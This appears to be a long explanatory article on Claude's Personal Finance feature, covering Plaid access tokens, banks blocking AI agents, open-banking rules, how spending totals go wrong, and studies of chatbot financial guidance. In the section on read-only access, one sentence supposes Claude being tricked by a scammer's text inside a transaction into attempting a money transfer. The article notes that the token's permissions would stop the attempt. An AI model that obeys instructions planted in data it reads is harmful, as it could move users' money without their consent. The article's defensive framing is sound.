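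Some companies still do it. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank blocks password sharing and screen scraping when it can, according to Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026). His wording implies that some gets through. Google's *Manage your accounts linked with Plaid (US only)* tells Google Pay users that Plaid "collects and uses your financial institution login info", though this undated help page doesn't say at which banks.

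Some Personal Finance users, most likely customers of small banks without a suitable sign-in page, may therefore still have to type their bank password into Plaid's window. Claude doesn't ask for or store the password, according to ABP Live's *Claude Can Read Your Bank Statements*.

Banks object to the older method because their systems cannot distinguish the program from the customer. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that such a program has all the customer's permissions, including the power to send money, and leaves no separate record of what it did. It also defeats the purpose of two-factor authentication, which is to keep out anyone who has only a stolen password. The only sure way for a customer to shut out one app is to change the password.

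These objections became more urgent in September 2026, when Meta released Muse, an AI agent that can fill out forms and buy things for its user. The following month, JPMorgan and Citigroup said that they, like Charles Schwab, block outside agents from signing in as customers. Wells Fargo allowed agents, but its new terms, effective 24 November, put the risk on the customer. None of the four banned read-only data sharing through approved connections.

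Banks have a commercial motive as well as a security one. Agents could automatically move customers' money out of checking accounts that pay about 0.1% interest and into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. The security concern is still valid, because a password gives a program far more power than it needs to add up someone's grocery bills.

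### Bank of America's warning

Bank of America told customers in October 2026 not to share their usernames and passwords with anyone, including an AI tool "that offers to act on your behalf", according to TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #514* quotes the bank as adding that customers who share them are "responsible for activity resulting from that access".

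The second statement may go further than the law does. BTC-ECHO's *Warnung vor der KI-Falle*, a German article about the warning, points out that the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers against unauthorised transfers. Customers who voluntarily share a password don't automatically lose every right to a refund, and much depends on whether they approved the particular transfer.

Linking an account to Personal Finance in the normal way doesn't go against the bank's advice, because Claude never receives the password. Typing the password into a chat or giving it to an agent that operates the bank's website would go against that advice.

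### What makes the access read-only

Personal Finance is read-only because of the permissions attached to the access token, so the limit holds even if Claude misbehaves. Plaid's transaction service accepts requests to fetch or refresh data, but not to make payments. If Claude tried to transfer money because it misunderstood a question or was tricked by a scammer's text in a transaction, the attempt would fail, since the token doesn't authorise transfers.

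Claude probably never handles the token. Replit stores each person's token and uses it when its AI agent needs data. If Anthropic built Personal Finance the same way, Claude requests transactions and receives them without seeing the token. A thief who stole a token would also need the developer's ID and secret to use it, because every request to Plaid includes them.

Plaid links can be read-only, but they don't have to be. Google Pay also uses Plaid for international money transfers. For those transfers, Google and Plaid store the full account and routing numbers, while Claude sees only the last four digits of an account number.

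MCP, the standard behind Claude's connectors, doesn't make a connection read-only by itself. Schwab is developing MCP connections that will let outside AI tools read balances but not move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that this restriction will come from the permissions Schwab sets.

### One transaction, as Plaid delivers it

Plaid's *Transactions*, the reference guide for developers, includes a sample record of a purchase at Walmart. These are its main fields:

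| Field | Sample value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $72.10 | Bank |
| Date authorised | 22 September 2023 | Bank |
| Date posted | 24 September 2023 | Bank |
| Description | PURCHASE WM SUPERCENTER #1700 | Bank's text, after light cleaning |
| Merchant | Walmart | Plaid's guess |
| Category | General merchandise, superstores | Plaid's guess |
| Confidence in the category | Very high (over 98%) | Plaid's own estimate |
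| Pending | No | Bank |

The full record also contains the store's street address, latitude and longitude. Plaid can usually supply a location for physical stores in large chains, but less often for small local businesses. An app doesn't have to pass every field on to its chatbot.

Plaid guesses the merchant and category because banks' descriptions are often cryptic. Another sample in the guide reads "Dd Doordash Burgerkin". Plaid identifies two businesses in that text, the delivery service DoorDash and Burger King. It names Burger King as the merchant and files the whole $28.34 under fast food, although some of it may have paid for delivery.

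Plaid gives developers a confidence rating for each guess. "High" means more than 90% confident, "medium" means moderately confident, and "low" means another category may fit better. For merchants, "low" means Plaid found no match in its records and only tidied up the bank's text.

Plaid typically fills in a category for 95% of transactions and a merchant name for 97% of those that have a merchant. These figures measure how often Plaid makes a guess, not how often its guesses are right.

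Plaid makes the guesses with an AI model trained on de-identified data from across its network. Robinson, Plaid's technology chief, wrote that the model classifies income 48% more accurately than before. He did not give the old method's accuracy, so readers can't tell from the figure how many mistakes remain.

A program can misread even the amount, because Plaid records purchases as positive numbers and deposits and refunds as negative ones. Software written for the opposite convention would count a salary as spending. Claude can then introduce other errors when it turns these records into an answer.

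### Why data arrives late and links break

A card payment starts out as pending and becomes posted when the money has moved. That usually takes one to five business days and in rare cases as long as fourteen, according to Plaid's *Transaction states*. Some banks, including Capital One and USAA, don't send pending transactions, so a purchase on a Capital One card may not appear in a linked app until it posts.

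Pending payments can also change. A restaurant charge may first appear without the tip, and the deposit that a hotel or petrol station reserves on a card may disappear without becoming a payment. When a payment posts, Plaid removes the pending record and sends a new one. An app has to delete the old record, or it will count the same payment twice.

Plaid also adds a delay because it typically checks each bank one to four times a day. Developers can pay extra to request an immediate update. Without one, a balance may come from a stored copy. These delays help explain why balances in Personal Finance can run a day or two behind the bank's records.

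A link can also stop working. Google's help page lists changed passwords, closed accounts, expired cards, banks' security maintenance and security checks that the connection doesn't support as causes. Replit says some banks also require the account holder to sign in again. Going through Plaid's window again usually fixes the link. Until then, the app has only old data for that account, and its monthly totals will be too low.

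### The right to share bank data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, gives Americans a right to electronic information about their own financial products. It doesn't specify how a bank must deliver the data or who may collect it for the customer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried to settle this in October 2024 with a rule that required banks to provide the data through a channel designed for software, to customers and to companies that customers had authorised. The rule also barred banks from charging for this access.

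No bank has yet had to comply with the rule. Bank trade groups sued on the day it came out. In August 2025 the CFPB, by then under the Trump administration, began to reconsider the rule. On 29 October, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*, a federal judge in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing it while it did so. The first deadline passed in 2026 without effect. National Law Review dates it to 1 April, and American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule* dates it to 30 June.

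According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the judge thought the banks would probably succeed in challenging the fixed deadlines, since the technical standards they needed might not exist in time. He made no specific finding on the ban on fees, so the court order did not settle that argument.

The CFPB sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review in August 2026 and had not published it by early November. According to an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, cited in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026), the bureau was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reported that experts expect either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on the details.

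Claude users therefore have a legal right to their bank data, but no federal rule in force requires their bank to give it to Plaid free of charge. In practice, the connection depends on agreements between banks and aggregators.

### What banks charge for it

In November 2025, JPMorgan reached deals that require the aggregators Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya to pay it, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase reaches a paid deal with data aggregators*. The bank lowered its initial demands during the talks and made concessions on how it would handle the aggregators' requests. The Paypers did not report the prices.

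JPMorgan found that only 13% of the data requests reaching its systems came from customers making transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. Plaid's routine checks for new transactions, which run whether or not anyone has opened the app, probably account for part of the rest. Banks argue that the CFPB's 2024 rule underestimated their cost of transferring so much data securely. The case against charging for the data is that customers agreed to these checks when they linked their accounts, and that an app can't warn them about an upcoming bill without recent data.

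Fees also give a bank some power over its competitors, because a high enough price for data would make rival tools more expensive to run. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*. JPMorgan's customers have not lost access so far, and Engadget named Chase among the banks that Plaid could connect when Personal Finance launched.

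Plaid charges developers a subscription for transaction data, so Anthropic presumably pays for as long as a user's bank stays linked. If banks charge Plaid more and Plaid passes on the cost, Anthropic would have a stronger reason to keep Personal Finance off its free plan or to update the data less often.

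## How does Claude turn transactions into an answer, and where can it go wrong?

Anthropic does not appear to have published the internal design of Personal Finance, but similar systems follow a common pattern. The model interprets the question, requests transactions through a tool, groups them by category, has code or a database add them up, and writes a reply. If code does the sums, the arithmetic is the most dependable part, and deciding which transactions to count is harder.

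### From a question to a number

When a user asks, "How much did I spend last month?", the model first has to identify the type of request. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a digital bank's assistant that sorts each message into one of six groups, including payments, past transactions, account details and spending insights. A general assistant like Claude may not need a separate sorting step, but it still has to interpret the question. "Last month" could mean the previous calendar month or the past 30 days, and some people would count money moved to savings as spent.

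The model then calls a tool to get the records. Anthropic's directory entry for Era Context describes one tool that lists transactions and others that analyse spending, compare two periods, forecast spending or list recurring charges. If a tool returns only a list of transactions, Claude still has to group and add them. A tool that analyses spending presumably returns totals that Era's software has already calculated. Anthropic has not said which approach Personal Finance uses.

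The tool's reply may also include a label showing whether the records are ready to read. *Add financial insights to your agent*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, includes a sample reply with this label for a savings account. If the records weren't ready, a program that ignored the label could tell someone they had spent nothing.

Some questions don't match any category. To answer "What did moving house cost me?", the model has to pick out the van hire, the deposit and perhaps the new curtains. In one method from *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents for mortgage lending, the model lists every transaction on a bank statement that might be relevant and rates its confidence in each. Code then removes those below a set threshold. Raising the threshold removes more unrelated purchases but can also remove relevant ones.

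Finally, Claude writes the reply, and it can misquote a number even if the sum was right. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) found that models often made mistakes when citing values from a table, with every model, table format and task tested. Larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to make fewer. A misquoted number doesn't always change the conclusion. Someone who earns $4,200 and spends about $2,300 is living within their income even if Claude gets the grocery bill wrong.

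Rocket Money's assistant, Rowan, splits this work into small pieces. In Anthropic's *Rocket Money on building agents that fix their own code*, the company's head of AI engineering, Chase Adams, said he would rather make five model calls in a row with little material in each than one call with a huge amount. He finds Claude most accurate when it has the least to read. He also said that when users think Rowan has invented something, the cause is a problem in the data. Adams was promoting his own product, but his explanation is plausible, because adding up faulty records correctly still gives a wrong total.

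### Why code should do the adding

A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text so far. To add up 150 purchases this way, it has to copy every amount and carry every digit correctly, and one mistake makes the total wrong. Code applies the same arithmetic to every row, so a longer list doesn't increase the risk of error.

*ASTRA* (2026), which presents a system for answering questions about tables, gives examples of the errors models can make without code. When other systems fed the numbers to a model as text, the model's total and the correct one were about 7% apart (48,154 and 51,596). Another question asked how many expense records had an empty summary. One system failed to find the empty entries, another gave the total number of records, and a third miscounted while going through them one by one. ASTRA's system wrote code to check each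 record and got the right answer, 26. The researchers chose these examples to demonstrate their own method, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

*SleuthBench* (2026) tests models by giving them a tool for running Python code instead of putting the table in the prompt, citing earlier studies that found models unreliable even at looking up a cell or retrieving a row. Its tables have 1,000 rows, and two years of a household's transactions could easily have more.

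Code can still calculate the wrong total. In *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), a model writes Python to answer questions about tables, and if the program fails to run, a model uses the error message to revise it up to three times. This wouldn't correct a program that counts a transfer to savings as spending, because the program would run without producing an error message.

It is not certain that Personal Finance uses code for every sum, although Claude can run code and the totals in Anthropic's examples are exact to the cent.

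### One month, worked through

Take an invented user who has linked a checking account, a savings account and a credit card. Income of $4,200 arrives in the checking account during the month, and these are the other transactions:

| Account | Transaction | Amount | Effect on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Rent | $1,500 | Adds $1,500 |
| Checking | Credit card payment | $900 | None |
| Checking | Transfer to savings | $500 | None |
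| Card | Groceries | $420 | Adds $420 |
| Card | Restaurants | $260 | Adds $260 |
| Card | Shoes | $180 | Adds $180 |
| Card | Subscription, charged twice at $20 | $40 | Adds $40 |
| Card | Refund | $60 | Subtracts $60 |

A program that adds up every outflow gets $3,800, counting $2,900 from checking and $900 on the card. The user spent only $2,340, which is the rent plus the card purchases, minus the refund. That total leaves out the card payment, which covers purchases already counted, and the $500 moved to savings, which the user still has. If the second subscription charge was a mistake and the company refunds it, spending falls to $2,320.

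The wrong spending total of $3,800 could affect the user's decisions, because it makes it look as if only $400 of the month's income is left. The user actually has $1,860 left, including the $500 in savings.

### Counting money twice, or not at all

OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, a help page for the rival feature, warns that a spending breakdown may be wrong if it includes transfers, credit card payments, reimbursements or duplicate pending transactions. In the invented month, $1,400 of the $1,460 error comes from the card payment and the transfer, and the other $60 comes from the refund.

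A spending total close to the user's income is a sign of double counting if their balances clearly rose that month. Asking Claude for the largest items in the total should show whether this happened, since a card payment or a transfer to the user's own savings would be near the top. Looking for two equal amounts is less reliable, because a card payment often covers the previous month's bill and rarely matches this month's purchases as closely as it does in this example.

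A $60 refund on $2,400 of purchases should reduce spending to $2,340. Ignoring the refund leaves spending at $2,400, and adding it as another purchase gives $2,460. A program might also count it as income, which would make both income and spending $60 too high but leave the difference between them correct. The user can ask Claude to find the refund and show how it changed the total.

A missing account changes what the program should do with a card payment. If the user hasn't linked the card, the $900 payment is the only record the program has of those purchases. It would report spending of $1,500 without the payment and $2,400 with it. The higher figure is close to the truth but doesn't show how much went to groceries or restaurants. If the savings account isn't linked, the $500 transfer may look like a purchase because the program can't see where the money went.

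A user can check for a missing account by asking Claude which accounts it used and comparing the list with the cards in their wallet. A month with no grocery spending can also be a sign that an account is missing. Even a linked account may have incomplete data, because some institutions share a balance but not the full transaction history, according to OpenAI.

### How often do programs choose the wrong category?

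Most category mistakes move money from one heading to another without changing the total. If $100 of the groceries came from a superstore and Claude files that purchase under general shopping, groceries fall to $320 but total spending stays at $2,340. A mistake is more serious when the category determines whether a payment counts as spending. If the user pays rent through a payment app and the program labels it a transfer, total spending drops to $840.

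A purchase doesn't always have one right category. The rules for sorting consumer bills in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) put restaurant meals, fresh food, snacks and tobacco under one heading, and put purchases that don't clearly fit a category into "Others". Under those rules, the invented user spent $680 on food and dining. Two apps can therefore report different food totals from the same transactions without either making a mistake.

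Most recent studies that measure errors deal with business records. *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tested several methods on the bank transactions of small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers split the data into five parts and tested each method on each part in turn, training it on the other four where needed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the right category 60.4% of the time when given detailed descriptions of the categories but no access to the company's past records. The researchers' own system, trained for the task, reached 73.4%, give or take 8.1 percentage points.

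The paper attributes the errors to the bank's descriptions, which are heavily abbreviated, use specialised terms and lack context. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o and would probably do better with the abbreviations, but they still couldn't tell from a superstore's name whether someone had bought food or a lamp.

A user's past transactions help categorize new ones. *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (2025) describes a system for Intuit's accounting program that ranked the right category first 68.67% of the time. The right category was among its top five suggestions 88.04% of the time, so users could easily fix many of its mistakes from a short list. Just looking up the user's most similar past transactions was right 65.80% of the time. That method suits a regular phone bill but works less well for a new shop, where there are few similar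 transactions to look up.

Accuracy also varies a lot between categories. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of items placed in a category that belong there with the share of the category's items that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.99 for accountancy fees, 0.82 for stationery and postage, and only 0.68 for directors' loan accounts, which record money moving between a company and its directors. It found only 64% of those items. If programs have the same trouble with transfers between a household's own accounts, errors in their least accurate category could distort total spending.

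More detailed records seem to help, but they don't remove the problem. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) used product-level purchase data, which is more informative than a shop's name on a bank statement. Its best reported method put 82.7% of 182,546 test purchases in the right broad product group, and 80.6% of a slightly smaller test set in the right narrower group. Weighted by money spent, the broad result was 82.6%, so the mistakes weren't confined to cheap items. These results may overstate the method's accuracy because they come from a way of splitting the data that the paper labels "naive".

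The studies suggest that a user with a few hundred transactions should expect some to be miscategorized, but none of these figures is an error rate for Claude. Businesses need finer categories than most households do, and Personal Finance also receives Plaid's predicted category for each transaction.

The easiest way to find miscategorized transactions is to look at the biggest purchases in each category, anything filed under "other", and any category where spending has jumped since the previous month. ChatGPT users can ask it to reclassify a transaction and remember the correction. Anthropic designed Claude not to remember chats that used linked accounts, so Claude users may have to make the same correction again next month, unless Personal Finance stores it some other way.

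### What will be left before payday?

Suppose the invented user has $1,300 in checking and two bills due before payday, one for $310 and one for $95. Claude subtracts both and forecasts that $895 will be left. If it has missed a $120 purchase that is still pending, only $775 will be left.

Claude should subtract a pending purchase only if the balance doesn't already reflect it. Banks often give both a current balance, which may not include pending payments, and an available balance, which usually does. If the $1,300 is the available balance, the bank has already deducted the $120, and the correct forecast is $895 after all. The user can check by looking at pending payments in the bank's app and asking Claude which balance it started from.

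A forecast also depends on finding every bill. A program that looks for monthly patterns should find a phone bill, but it could miss an annual insurance premium, which might appear only twice in two years of transactions. The user can ask for the list of expected bills and check whether any are missing.

The $895 forecast also assumes that the user buys nothing else before payday. At $420 a month, groceries cost about $14 a day, so ten days of groceries paid for from checking would reduce the forecast to $755. Anthropic's payday example likewise mentions four upcoming payments but not the food the user will buy in the meantime.

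### Two charges that look the same

Anthropic says Claude can point out charges that "hit twice". The invented user's $20 subscription fits that description, but the subscription company may have done nothing wrong. Two people in the household may each pay for a subscription with the same card. A service that bills every four weeks can charge twice in one calendar month, for example on the 1st and the 29th. The two entries could also be the pending and posted versions of one payment, or the user may have linked the same account twice. *Guide to Connecting Your Accounts*, a help page from the budgeting app Monarch, tells people who see duplicates to check for a double link.

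The dates, amounts and merchant names Claude can see may not be enough to tell the explanations apart. The user can first check whether the bank's app shows two posted charges. If it does, the receipts or the subscription company's account page should show whether both are valid. If every purchase on the card appears twice in Claude, the card was probably linked twice.

Claude can also undercount spending. If it treats the second charge as an error and removes it from the total right away, it will report $2,320, but spending is $2,340 until the refund arrives.

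### Can a model spot faulty records?

A better model might notice a duplicate or a missing amount before adding anything up. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tables with deliberate faults, such as missing values, impossible values and inconsistent formats. The models tested were Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini.

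In one experiment, the researchers moved the faulty rows around without changing the table's contents or the correct answer. A model succeeded only if it found every faulty row that mattered to the question. Without code to help, the models succeeded between 43.9% and 61.1% of the time when the faulty rows were near the top, and between 59.4% and 72.8% of the time when the same rows were near the bottom. The models also did worse when the faulty rows were far apart. A household's transactions usually appear in date order, so two charges for the same subscription may have weeks of other purchases between them.

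In another experiment, the researchers asked models questions about 154 faulty tables in three versions: the original, one with the errors marked, and one that people had repaired. Marking the errors made little difference. When the models could use code, their accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher with the repaired tables than with the marked ones, depending on the model. The marks showed where the errors were but didn't indicate whether to correct a value or leave out the whole row.

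These tables weren't bank records and none of the models was Claude, so the percentages don't apply to Personal Finance. But the result suggests that users should give precise corrections. "Leave out the second $20 charge" is safer than "one of these charges is wrong" because it tells Claude how to handle the error.

Zhang and colleagues also had models inspect each table in several random orders, then follow explicit instructions for handling the errors they reported. On 313 questions, this raised the accuracy of five models by 3.8 to 18.5 points compared with using code alone, though one model's improvement was small enough to be chance. The extra inspections also make each answer more expensive, so a company might not use the method for every routine question.

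### Checking Claude's figures

Anthropic advises users to ask Claude for the transactions behind a number and to check important figures with the bank. Double counting and wrong categories are easier to find in the list of transactions, though it won't show purchases on an unlinked card, which Claude can't see. The bank's app is better for checking a balance or a pending payment, but it can't confirm a spending total that includes cards from other banks.

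Users can also check a month's total without relying on Claude's list. Income minus spending should equal the change in what they have across all their accounts. The check leaves out investments because their value can change without any income or spending. In the invented month, checking rises by $1,300, savings rise by $500 and the card debt falls by $60. The total gain of $1,860 matches $4,200 of income minus $2,340 of spending. The mistaken spending total of $3,800 would leave $1,460 unexplained. This check wouldn't catch groceries filed under shopping, since that mistake doesn't change the total.

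## How good is a chatbot's financial guidance, and who answers for mistakes?

Recent AI models give mostly sensible general guidance on saving and investing, but they are worse at tailoring it to the person who asks. No independent study appears to have tested the guidance in Personal Finance, so the evidence comes from tests of other chatbots and of Claude models without linked accounts. The user will usually bear any loss from following the guidance. US law places special duties on people who give investment advice, but those duties mostly don't cover budgeting help.

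### Facts, guidance and investment advice

The September screen mentioned plans as well as spending. A plan requires more than a correct total, so how much can go wrong depends on what the user asks.

Some questions only need facts from the account. Malik's *Claude can now analyze your spending with its new Personal Finance tool* gives the example "Where did my money go this month?" The user can check the answer against the bank's records.

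Other questions call for general guidance, such as which debt to pay first. Suppose someone owes $3,000 on a card that charges 27% a year and $1,000 on a card that charges 18%. Paying $1,000 off the first card saves about $270 a year in interest, compared with $180 for the second, so the usual advice is to start with the first. Some people would still do better to clear the smaller debt first, because having one fewer bill encourages them to keep going. The user would have to give Claude both rates.

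An investment recommendation is advice to buy or sell a specific asset, such as selling Apple shares and buying a certain bond fund. Whether the advice is good depends on the user's age, debts, taxes and other savings, and nobody can confirm it from a bank statement.

### What studies of household guidance found

The most detailed study is *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for help with spending and investing, and kept the 952 responses that passed their checks. They sent these requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of 1,000 people who followed its advice every year from age 22. They then compared the simulated lives with the respondents' real finances and with an economic model of how people should save and invest over a lifetime, rather than grading each answer individually.

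In one simulated year, a 26-year-old who earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved wanted to go out more without sacrificing those savings. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping three to six months of expenses somewhere safe, investing perhaps 15–25% of income, and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account for fun. A second model converted this advice into amounts for the simulation, with $44,378 to spend that year and $17,845 to save, mostly in broad share funds.

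Advice like this would have improved on most respondents' habits. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 saved by age 30. They mostly invested in diversified funds, and held less in shares as they aged past 45.

GPT-5.2 did worse when circumstances changed. Its advice led people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it, and led retired people to spend too little. Its advice also let portfolios drift from their intended mix as prices moved. The main results were similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

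GPT-5.2 also recommended putting more into diversified share funds when men wrote the requests than when women did. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third, which is harder to justify, remained when the researchers labelled identical requests as coming from a man or a woman.

The simulation provides good evidence about saving habits, but it leaves out credit management, housing and insurance, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 would choose the right debt to pay first.

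Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models recommend investments for 1,000 invented clients from a menu of 20 products. They used statistical analysis to find which client details best predicted the portfolios, but did not grade the portfolios themselves. The client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o's share allocations and 55% for the full GPT-5.4 model's.

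Ross and Lo conclude that these models provide the appearance of personal advice. Someone who will need their money next year, for instance, may be willing to take risks but unable to afford a loss. But risk tolerance should carry a lot of weight, and an earlier study that found the same pattern considered it broadly appropriate. The invented clients' ages, incomes and savings were also almost unrelated to one another, unlike those of real households. The lower figure for GPT-5.4 suggests that the problem is shrinking.

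*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The financial part used six questions on each of four themes, including debt and home ownership. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, it rated the answers about 5, or "safe". Given information that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of a low income combined with heavy debt and poor health, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For moderately vulnerable users, such information hardly changed its ratings of financial answers.

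An AI judge is a weak substitute for a financial adviser in rating guidance. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI on professional finance tasks, an AI judge's grades had a correlation of only 0.20 with human experts' grades, where 1 is a perfect match. A detailed marking guide raised the correlation to 0.63. Kempermann and colleagues refined the instructions for their judge, o3, but did not check its ratings against human ones on a large scale. The drop in ratings appeared with all three models, but o3 may simply lower its ratings whenever it reads about hardship.

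The British consumer organisation Which? found many factual mistakes when it put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five AI tools in 2026. Its researchers marked the answers, and accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. ChatGPT invented a savings product, and two tools quoted capital gains tax rates that were out of date since October 2024. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said it got different results with search turned on.

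Which? had found a similar weakness in 2025, when it asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not notice that the allowance was only £20,000. Linking accounts wouldn't prevent such mistakes, because transaction lists don't include tax rules.

Older studies are mainly of historical interest because much more capable models have since replaced those available at the time. *Can AI Help with Your Personal Finances?* (2024) tested ten models, including Claude 3 Opus. That year, Lo and Ross discussed retirement planning with ChatGPT and argued that language models had potential as advisers but needed safeguards based on an adviser's legal duties.

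### OpenAI's test, and tests for professionals

OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to evaluate ChatGPT on difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model when Finances launched, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The score combines the experts' ratings with a measure of accuracy.

OpenAI designed the test and sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. Its announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or a human adviser's score, so readers can't tell whether a professional would score higher or lower than 79. Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable score for Personal Finance.

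GPT-5.5 scored 60% on Finance Agent, a benchmark from the testing company Vals AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the benchmark measures tasks such as analysing companies' earnings reports. The graders in *FrontierFinance* looked at whether other people could verify and maintain the financial models that AI systems built.

These skills have little to do with deciding whether to pay off a credit card or build an emergency fund, so a model could do well at one kind of work and badly at the other. An analyst's task usually comes with documents that contain the answer, but a household's decision may depend on how secure someone's job is or whether a relative could help in a crisis. A good adviser has to notice when the user hasn't mentioned such facts.

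### Does account data improve the advice?

No independent study appears to have compared the same chatbot's advice with and without linked accounts. OpenAI's announcement includes the company's own comparison, in which account data improved ChatGPT's savings plan. The plan made without the data listed subscriptions among the three most useful areas to cut. Subscriptions were a small cost for this user, so the plan made with the data concentrated on restaurants, shopping, transport and groceries.

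The promised saving of about $705 a month, however, doesn't follow from the plan's own figures. The spending totals cover 1 February to 9 May, which is exactly 14 weeks. Converting them to monthly averages gives much smaller savings:

| Category | Average month | Proposed monthly limit | Saving at that limit | Saving in ChatGPT's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and drinks | $500 | $450 | $50 | $200 |
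| Shopping | $390 | $300 | $90 | $200 |
| Transport | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries and household | $665 | $540–$650 | $15–$125 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | $130 | None; cancel one or two | $30, as in the plan | $30 |

The account data made ChatGPT's plan more specific, but its numbers were wrong. A user who kept to every limit in the plan would save between $235 and $345 a month, less than half the total given in the plan. ChatGPT also suggested moving $500 a month into savings automatically, so the user would need at least another $155 a month.

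Studies that gave models more information have had mixed results. When Choukhmane and colleagues replaced people's own requests with a structured description of their finances, GPT-5.2 did better at keeping spending steady and relied less on rules of thumb, but it didn't adjust portfolios more actively. The structured version also included an instruction to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning, so the extra data may not account for all of the improvement. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question, but this didn't fully close the gap in safety ratings.

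Inaccurate information can make advice worse. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory study in which 64 participants played investors with set preferences and discussed individual shares with an AI adviser. The researchers compared participants' ratings of the shares with a financial expert's. When the AI had misunderstood an investor's preferences, its advice had little effect or steered the participant towards unsuitable shares. Participants also preferred an outgoing AI adviser to a more reserved one, even though the outgoing one gave worse advice.

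Bank data is more reliable than a user's memory of past spending, but it can be misleading. Claude may tell someone to start an emergency fund because the account that holds their existing fund isn't linked. BenefitsPRO points out that linked accounts also don't show home equity, the part of a home's value that the owner has paid for. Account data probably helps most when the answer depends directly on spending or balances. There is little evidence that it helps a model judge how much risk a person can afford.

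### Who counts as an investment adviser?

In the US, the main law is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It generally defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about securities such as shares, bonds and investment funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, interprets compensation broadly, so a monthly subscription could count.

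Budgeting help mostly falls outside the Act because a grocery bill, a credit card debt or an ordinary savings account is not a security. Claude can therefore tell a user to cancel a gym membership or pay off a card without giving investment advice. The distinction is less clear when a user asks whether to put $5,000 into a savings account or the stock market. Under SEC staff guidance from 1987, comparing securities with other investments counts as advice about securities, even if the adviser doesn't name a particular share.

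The Act also excludes genuine newspapers and financial publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to investment newsletters because they gave every reader the same impersonal advice. The exclusion would be harder to apply to a chatbot that bases its answers on one person's accounts.

Anyone the Act covers as an adviser is a fiduciary and must act in the client's best interest. Advisers must understand the client's circumstances well enough to give suitable advice, must not put their own interests first, and must fully disclose any conflicts. Ross and Lo note that robo-advisers, which are automated investment services, have the same duties. It would be hard to meet these duties with a model that chose investments mainly by stated risk tolerance.

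A fiduciary doesn't guarantee results. The SEC can punish an adviser who breaks the rules, but the Supreme Court decided in 1979 that clients can use the Investment Advisers Act only to cancel the contract and recover their fees. To recover investment losses, a client usually has to rely on other law, such as state law. A user who gets a bad budget from a chatbot has less legal protection, because general consumer law bans deceptive claims about a product but doesn't require a budgeting tool to act in the user's best interest.

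### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell users

OpenAI says on a help page that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, registered investment adviser, broker-dealer, tax preparer or law firm. Its answers are for "informational and planning purposes only", and users are responsible for their own decisions. The questions OpenAI suggests on the page include how much cash to keep in a checking account, how to pay down credit card debt and how a portfolio is allocated, but not which shares to buy.

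Anthropic says it didn't design Personal Finance to give investment advice. The design partly supports this, because Claude can't see a user's investment holdings. But Claude still knows a lot about investments, and a user can type in a list of holdings.

Anthropic's general consumer terms go further than the statement. They forbid using Claude to make investment decisions or to give or receive advice about financial products, according to ConductAtlas' undated summary, *Prohibition on Financial Advice and Securities Reliance*. Many users probably don't know this. Engadget told its readers they could connect their accounts to get "personalized financial advice".

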